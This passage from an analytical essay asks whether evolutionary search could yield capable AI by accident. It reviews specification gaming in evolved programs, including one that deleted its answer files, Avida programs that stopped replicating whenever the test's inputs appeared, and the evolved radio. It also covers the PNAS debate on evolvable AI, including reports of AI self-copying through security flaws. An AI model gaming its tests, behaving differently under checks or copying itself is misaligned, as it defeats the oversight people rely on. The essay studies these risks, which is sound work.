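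These results show that the argument against finding capable AI in random code depends on the starting point, though they don't refute it. A search no longer has to start from random code, because developers have published the weights of capable models, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them. A short run can start with a capable program or one close to it. The vast number of other possible programs then offers no protection, because the search never has to visit them.

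We also can't infer much about such a run from how rare capable programs are in random code (2) or how much computation evolution used (4). The remaining questions are whether selection can cover the remaining distance to a capable program (3) and whether the task rewards doing so (5).

### What a short run could add to a trained model

A run that starts from a capable model can only change what that model does. If the model starts far below that level, nothing in these experiments suggests that a night of selection would be enough to make it capable. An accident is most plausible with a model just short of general capability, where a modest improvement could be enough. Even then, the result would be less surprising, since an operator who starts with a nearly capable model has good reason to expect a capable one.

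A short run can greatly improve a particular skill. The Llama model in the Countdown experiment went from 8% to 61%, and its operators might reasonably have concluded from the first figure that it couldn't do arithmetic puzzles. A test can badly understate what a model can do, especially when the model gives right answers in the wrong format. A run that removes such an obstacle could reveal broad abilities that nobody knew about. To the people running it, this would look like capable AI emerging by accident, though the abilities would have come from the original training.

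None of these studies shows a short run giving broad ability to a model that lacked it, and the closest evidence is discouraging. When Gan and Isola compared 500 random changes on seven tasks, from mathematics to chemistry and story writing, the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, especially in larger models. Selecting for one skill would therefore tend to find a specialist. The gains they found also levelled off as models grew and as they tried more random changes. They suggest that further gains may require searching farther from the trained weights, where good solutions could again be extremely rare.

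Researchers disagree about how much tuning with an evolution strategy harms a model's existing abilities. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving short answers and found that its other behaviour changed less with an evolution strategy than with reinforcement learning. Some of the models trained with reinforcement learning learned to answer in meaningless symbols, but none of the evolved models did. In January 2026, however, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* reported that tuning on Countdown steadily eroded an earlier skill. The evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as reinforcement learning did.

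*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (August 2026) argued that large changes to a model's weights need not cause forgetting. With suitable settings, models largely kept their other abilities, and the losses reported earlier were better explained by overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to a small set of examples. A haulage company that tested candidates on only one week of deliveries might therefore end up with a model that was better at that week's schedule but worse at everything else.

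## Whether general intelligence would arise without being selected for

Premise 5 is that nothing in an ordinary run selects for general intelligence. If so, a capable AI could appear only as a by-product of selection for something else. Genetic algorithms have a reputation for producing unintended results, so it matters what those results have been.

A run can reach its goal by unexpected means or produce a side ability that the operators neither asked for nor foresaw. Researchers have documented many examples of both. An unexpected general intelligence would be a far larger surprise, and nobody has reported one from a genetic algorithm.

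### The evolved radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution* describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The target rate was 25,000 times a second. Layzell plugged ten transistors into a board of electronic switches, and each candidate was one setting of the switches. A computer ran the genetic algorithm but tested every candidate as a real circuit.

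In early trials Layzell gave points only for oscillation. The search got nowhere, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. Layzell then added a stepping stone by giving points for any strong output, even noise. For signals above 60 cycles a second, the score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among 20 samples taken over two milliseconds. A circuit therefore scored well if its output was strong, steady and close to the target.

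Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the circuits amplified radio waves from nearby computers. These waves happened to be steady enough over two milliseconds to earn points.

Many of the circuits that didn't oscillate also reacted when somebody's hand came close. This reaction didn't raise their fitness scores, but was a by-product of the extreme electrical sensitivity that a radio receiver needs. General intelligence could arise as a by-product in the same way only if some simpler ability that was selected for already contained nearly everything general intelligence requires.

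The radio was a surprise, but the circuit only amplified the signal. The successful oscillators were just as specialised. Replacing the transistors in a typical one with nominally identical transistors changed its frequency by as much as 30%, and some oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio. A programmer has to specify every way the simulated environment can affect a circuit, and nobody would have thought to include stray signals from office computers. Software for scoring lorry schedules limits its candidates in a similar way. But real software often has ways around such limits that its programmers overlooked.

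### Surprises inside the computer

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers for stories about evolutionary runs that had surprised them, and published 32 in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, GenProg, a system that evolves repairs to faulty programs, scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and without any answers to compare against, the test gave every candidate a perfect score.

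In another trial, GenProg had to repair a program that sometimes sorted lists wrongly. The test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and the winning repair always returned an empty list.

The computer artist Karl Sims had a similar problem in 1994 with virtual creatures built from blocks. He wanted them to evolve ways of walking, so he scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained plenty of speed by falling over, which required no limbs or sense of balance.

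The collection also includes unexpected abilities that didn't depend on a mistake in the test. In one experiment, programs had to follow a trail of food and lost points for stepping off it. They could sense food and turns but not the end of the trail, so the researchers expected even the best program to take one step too many. One program got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the right number, though nobody had asked for counting. But a fixed count works only for a trail of that length, so this ability was as narrow as the others.

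Lehman and colleagues looked for the most striking of 90 submissions. An accidental general intelligence would have been the most striking of all, so its absence is good evidence that nobody knew of such a case by 2018. It is weaker evidence about what larger runs might produce, since most of these experiments used small programs and little computing power.

### Why a narrow test produces a narrow program

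The towers and the empty list were the easiest ways to score well. Making the tests harder to cheat doesn't always prevent such shortcuts. In another experiment from the collection, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune tried to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which foods were poisonous. They changed the poisonous foods at random in each generation so that no network could inherit the answer. High-scoring networks still evolved with almost no connections, and they ignored what the food looked like.

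The experimenters had always alternated safe food and poison, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of what had last been right. The problem disappeared when they randomised the order. Tests that vary in one respect can still reward a trick if they are predictable in another. Similarly, AutoML-Zero's programs had memorised the answer when they faced only one task.

General ability also has costs that a narrow trick avoids. It needs more working code, which gives mutation more places to do damage. Suppose each instruction has a 1% chance of mutating when a program is copied, and any change to an essential instruction ruins the program. A simple scheduler with 20 essential instructions survives copying with a probability of 0.99^20, or 82%. For a general learner with 500, the figure is 0.99^500, or 0.7%. If both earn the same score, the scheduler leaves more than 120 times as many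 working offspring in each generation. (Operators can reduce this penalty by lowering the mutation rate for longer programs or by copying the best programs unchanged.)

A learner also takes longer to run, because it spends part of each test learning. This puts it at a disadvantage whenever the test has a time limit or rewards speed.

Longer programs aren't necessarily at a disadvantage. Lehman and colleagues describe a common problem called bloat, in which evolved programs fill up with code that does nothing. This code can be an advantage because mutations that land in it do no harm. But if code for some wider ability doesn't raise a program's score, selection doesn't preserve it, and mutations gradually destroy it.

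If the tasks are varied enough, a general learner can be a shorter program than a collection of task-specific tricks. Suppose each task can be solved by its own 64-bit trick, while a single learner of 16,000 bits could handle them all. The tricks for ten tasks take up only 640 bits, but with more than 250 tasks the learner is shorter. Evolution might still accumulate tricks, because each one raises the score as soon as it works, while half a learner may not raise it at all.

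Bird and Layzell note the same pattern in biology, where only organisms from highly variable environments have general solutions. A haulage company's schedules vary from week to week, but the task is always to schedule lorries. Even a test that prevented memorisation would favour a program that is good at scheduling, and would not favour one that also learned chemistry.

### Selection that nobody intended

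A test that looks narrow can select for general ability without anyone intending it. Developers score language models on predicting the next word in text that covers nearly every subject people write about, and doing this well takes knowledge and skills from many fields. A genetic algorithm that scored its candidates on predicting enough varied text would select for general ability in a similar way.

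Competition between programs could create varied problems without any text. When one program improves, the others face a harder opponent, so a trick that used to work may stop working. Selection could then favor an ability to deal with unfamiliar opponents, despite its drawbacks. Human intelligence evolved without anyone aiming for it, and competition between animals may have been part of the reason.

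Competition can quickly produce complicated behaviour. In Tierra, a system the biologist Tom Ray developed in 1990, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting it before anything interesting happened, but according to Lehman and colleagues, the first run that didn't crash produced parasites that copied themselves by using their neighbours' code. Other programs became immune, new parasites got round the immunity, and hyper-parasites took processor time from the parasites.

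Yet the parasites succeeded because they were simpler than their hosts. They had lost the code for copying, which made them shorter, so copying them took less computation. Competition can favour a simple way of exploiting others as easily as it favours intelligence.

### Evolution in a world without a fitness function

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025), from Harvard University's Kempner Institute, describes a much larger experiment in which agents have no goal or reward. A small neural network controls each agent's movements on a grid. The agent needs water, energy and biomass (the material of its body) to survive, and once it has collected enough, it can produce a child with a slightly altered copy of its network. Agents that gather resources well leave more descendants, so selection happens without a fitness function.

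The largest worlds had 1,024 by 1,024 squares, and populations exceeded 60,000. A run of two million steps in a world that size took about ten hours on one H100 chip, so these were short runs.

In one set of experiments by Bejjani and colleagues, the world was a beach beside an ocean. Agents from the ocean wandered onto the land, failed to find their way back and died, so biomass built up on the beach and declined in the water. In a typical run without a compass, the population died out after about 185,000 steps. When the researchers gave the agents a compass, some evolved to walk inland to eat and then return to the water. This happened in every run with a compass in worlds of at least 256 by 256 squares, but less reliably in smaller ones.

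Agents that could also see the squares around them moved less and ate more than blind agents. They attacked other agents less often, but about three quarters of their attacks killed. Nobody had rewarded foraging or hunting, so the experiment shows that useful behaviour can arise from the pressure to survive.

The agents did best where a simple rule was enough. On an island or a narrow strip of land between two seas, walking straight east or west always leads back to water, and trips inland evolved in all eight runs with a compass. No such rule works around a lake or a channel, where trips inland evolved in five of eight runs. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that the lack of an easy rule explains the difference.

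The agents also could not have become capable AI, however long the run lasted. Their networks had no memory, and the weights stayed fixed during an agent's life, so no individual could learn. The researchers had supplied the senses and a short list of possible actions, including eating, attacking and reproducing, so evolution only had to determine when agents used each action.

The agents' neural networks also did little computation. If 60,000 agents had lived throughout the run, each with a network of 25,000 weights, their networks together would have used about 6 × 10^15 FLOP. That is about twice what the eight-core laptop can do in a night, and 25 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's estimate for biological evolution. Most of the chip's capacity was used for other work or not used at all.

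*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), the institute's own account, reports that the team is now building larger worlds spread over several chips. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, hopes to see behaviour like that of an octopus or a bird, but doesn't know whether that would take an enormous world or only a small, well-designed one.

This work weakens premise 5 for rich, competitive worlds, where operators don't choose what to select for and can't be sure what selection will favour. But a team that built such a world to study intelligence would not be producing intelligence entirely by accident. A games company evolving characters for entertainment would be a better example of an accident. The game NERO, released in 2005, evolved its robot characters during play. Lehman and colleagues report that during its development the robots unexpectedly evolved a wiggle that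 exploited a software bug and let them walk up walls.

### The debate over evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal PNAS about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which systems succeed and control how they reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and people lose that control. They argue that debates about AI safety have underrated this risk.

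The argument in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* doesn't depend on human-level intelligence. Its example is the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals although it has no intelligence. A program that copied itself efficiently could likewise do harm by taking resources that people need. Attempts to remove it would favour the copies best able to escape, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

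In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, later condensed for PNAS, the philosopher Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but denies that it is close. He argues that today's AI is domesticated, because people decide which versions survive, and companies, regulators and customers all favour obedient and helpful systems. He and the philosopher Simon Friederich had already distinguished domesticated from "feral" AI in *The Selfish Machine*, where they agreed that AI could become a grave danger if it reproduced without supervision.

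One disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites coding agents and the system keeps the promising versions. The PNAS paper describes it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that it is still selective breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce.

The two sides also disagree about whether selecting for intelligence makes AI harder to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system escape control, whereas farmers bred animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which had no effect on human control. Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. That is weak evidence about systems that can act outside a chessboard, but it fits premise 5 fairly well, because the work on chess programs improved only their chess.

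In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledged that this copying was "not yet a consequence of evolution" but warned that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

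Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that a language model gains nothing from deceiving anyone, because its reproduction doesn't depend on deception, and that selfish drives would need a long history of blind selection. Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Very little of this concerns intelligence arising from nothing.

| Claim | Made by | What must already exist |
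|---|---|---|
| Self-copying programs evolve cheating and parasitism | Müller and colleagues, in the abstract reprinted by The Living Library | Very simple programs that can copy themselves |
| Selection for cognitive ability may erode human control | Müller and colleagues, as reported by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research | AI that developers are already making more intelligent |
| AI can copy itself by exploiting security flaws | Müller and colleagues | A capable language model |
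| AI stays docile while people control its reproduction | Boudry | AI bred to be useful |
| Unsupervised evolution could produce selfish drives | Both sides | AI that can survive and reproduce on its own |

Only the claim about cheating and parasitism applies to programs as simple as those in a small genetic algorithm, and it predicts selfish behaviour, not intelligence. Szathmáry comes closest to a claim about the origin of intelligence in the institute's announcement, where he points out that evolution created the human mind. But he and Steels expect AI developers to apply evolution to systems that already exist. Whichever side is right about those systems, a lorry-scheduling run is no more likely to turn random code into a capable AI.

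### Would the operators notice?

If a capable AI did appear in a short run, its score might not reveal it. In a delivery scheduling task, for example, a capable program couldn't outscore a narrow program that had also found the best possible schedule. The evolved radio was hard to detect for a similar reason. It scored like a promising oscillator, and Layzell discovered the difference only by examining the signal with an oscilloscope.

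If the score suddenly jumps to near perfect early in a run, experience suggests looking for a bug before suspecting intelligence. In 1997 the engineer Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied forces too large for the simulator to store, so it recorded them as zero.

Program length would be more informative. Many runs set a maximum, and a limit of a few dozen bytes almost certainly rules out a capable AI in ordinary code. Where programs can grow freely, operators would have to allow for bloat, which they could do by deleting one piece of code at a time and checking whether the program's behaviour changed. If thousands of a scheduler's instructions proved essential, it would deserve a closer look, although they might only be a long list of special cases.

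Running time is another clue that a program may be learning. The fastest tests are too short for a large neural network to process even one word, so they would cut off such a program before it had done anything. In longer tests, a program that was learning would probably take much more time than a simple scheduling rule, but so would one that was stuck in a loop or full of junk code, or bloat. Lehman and colleagues report that bloat made early genetic-programming runs extremely slow.

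Operators who started from a trained model would have fewer clues. Tuning its weights changes neither their number nor the time needed to process a word, and a higher score might mean only that the model had learned the right answer format. They would need to test it on unrelated subjects before and after the run. (In a letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a different check, which would measure how far a deployed AI system is able to evolve.)

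Even a separate test can give the wrong result. The computer scientist Charles Ofria once tried to stop Avida's programs from evolving faster replication. After each mutation, the system tested the new program in isolation and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs, which were always the same. When Ofria randomised the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.
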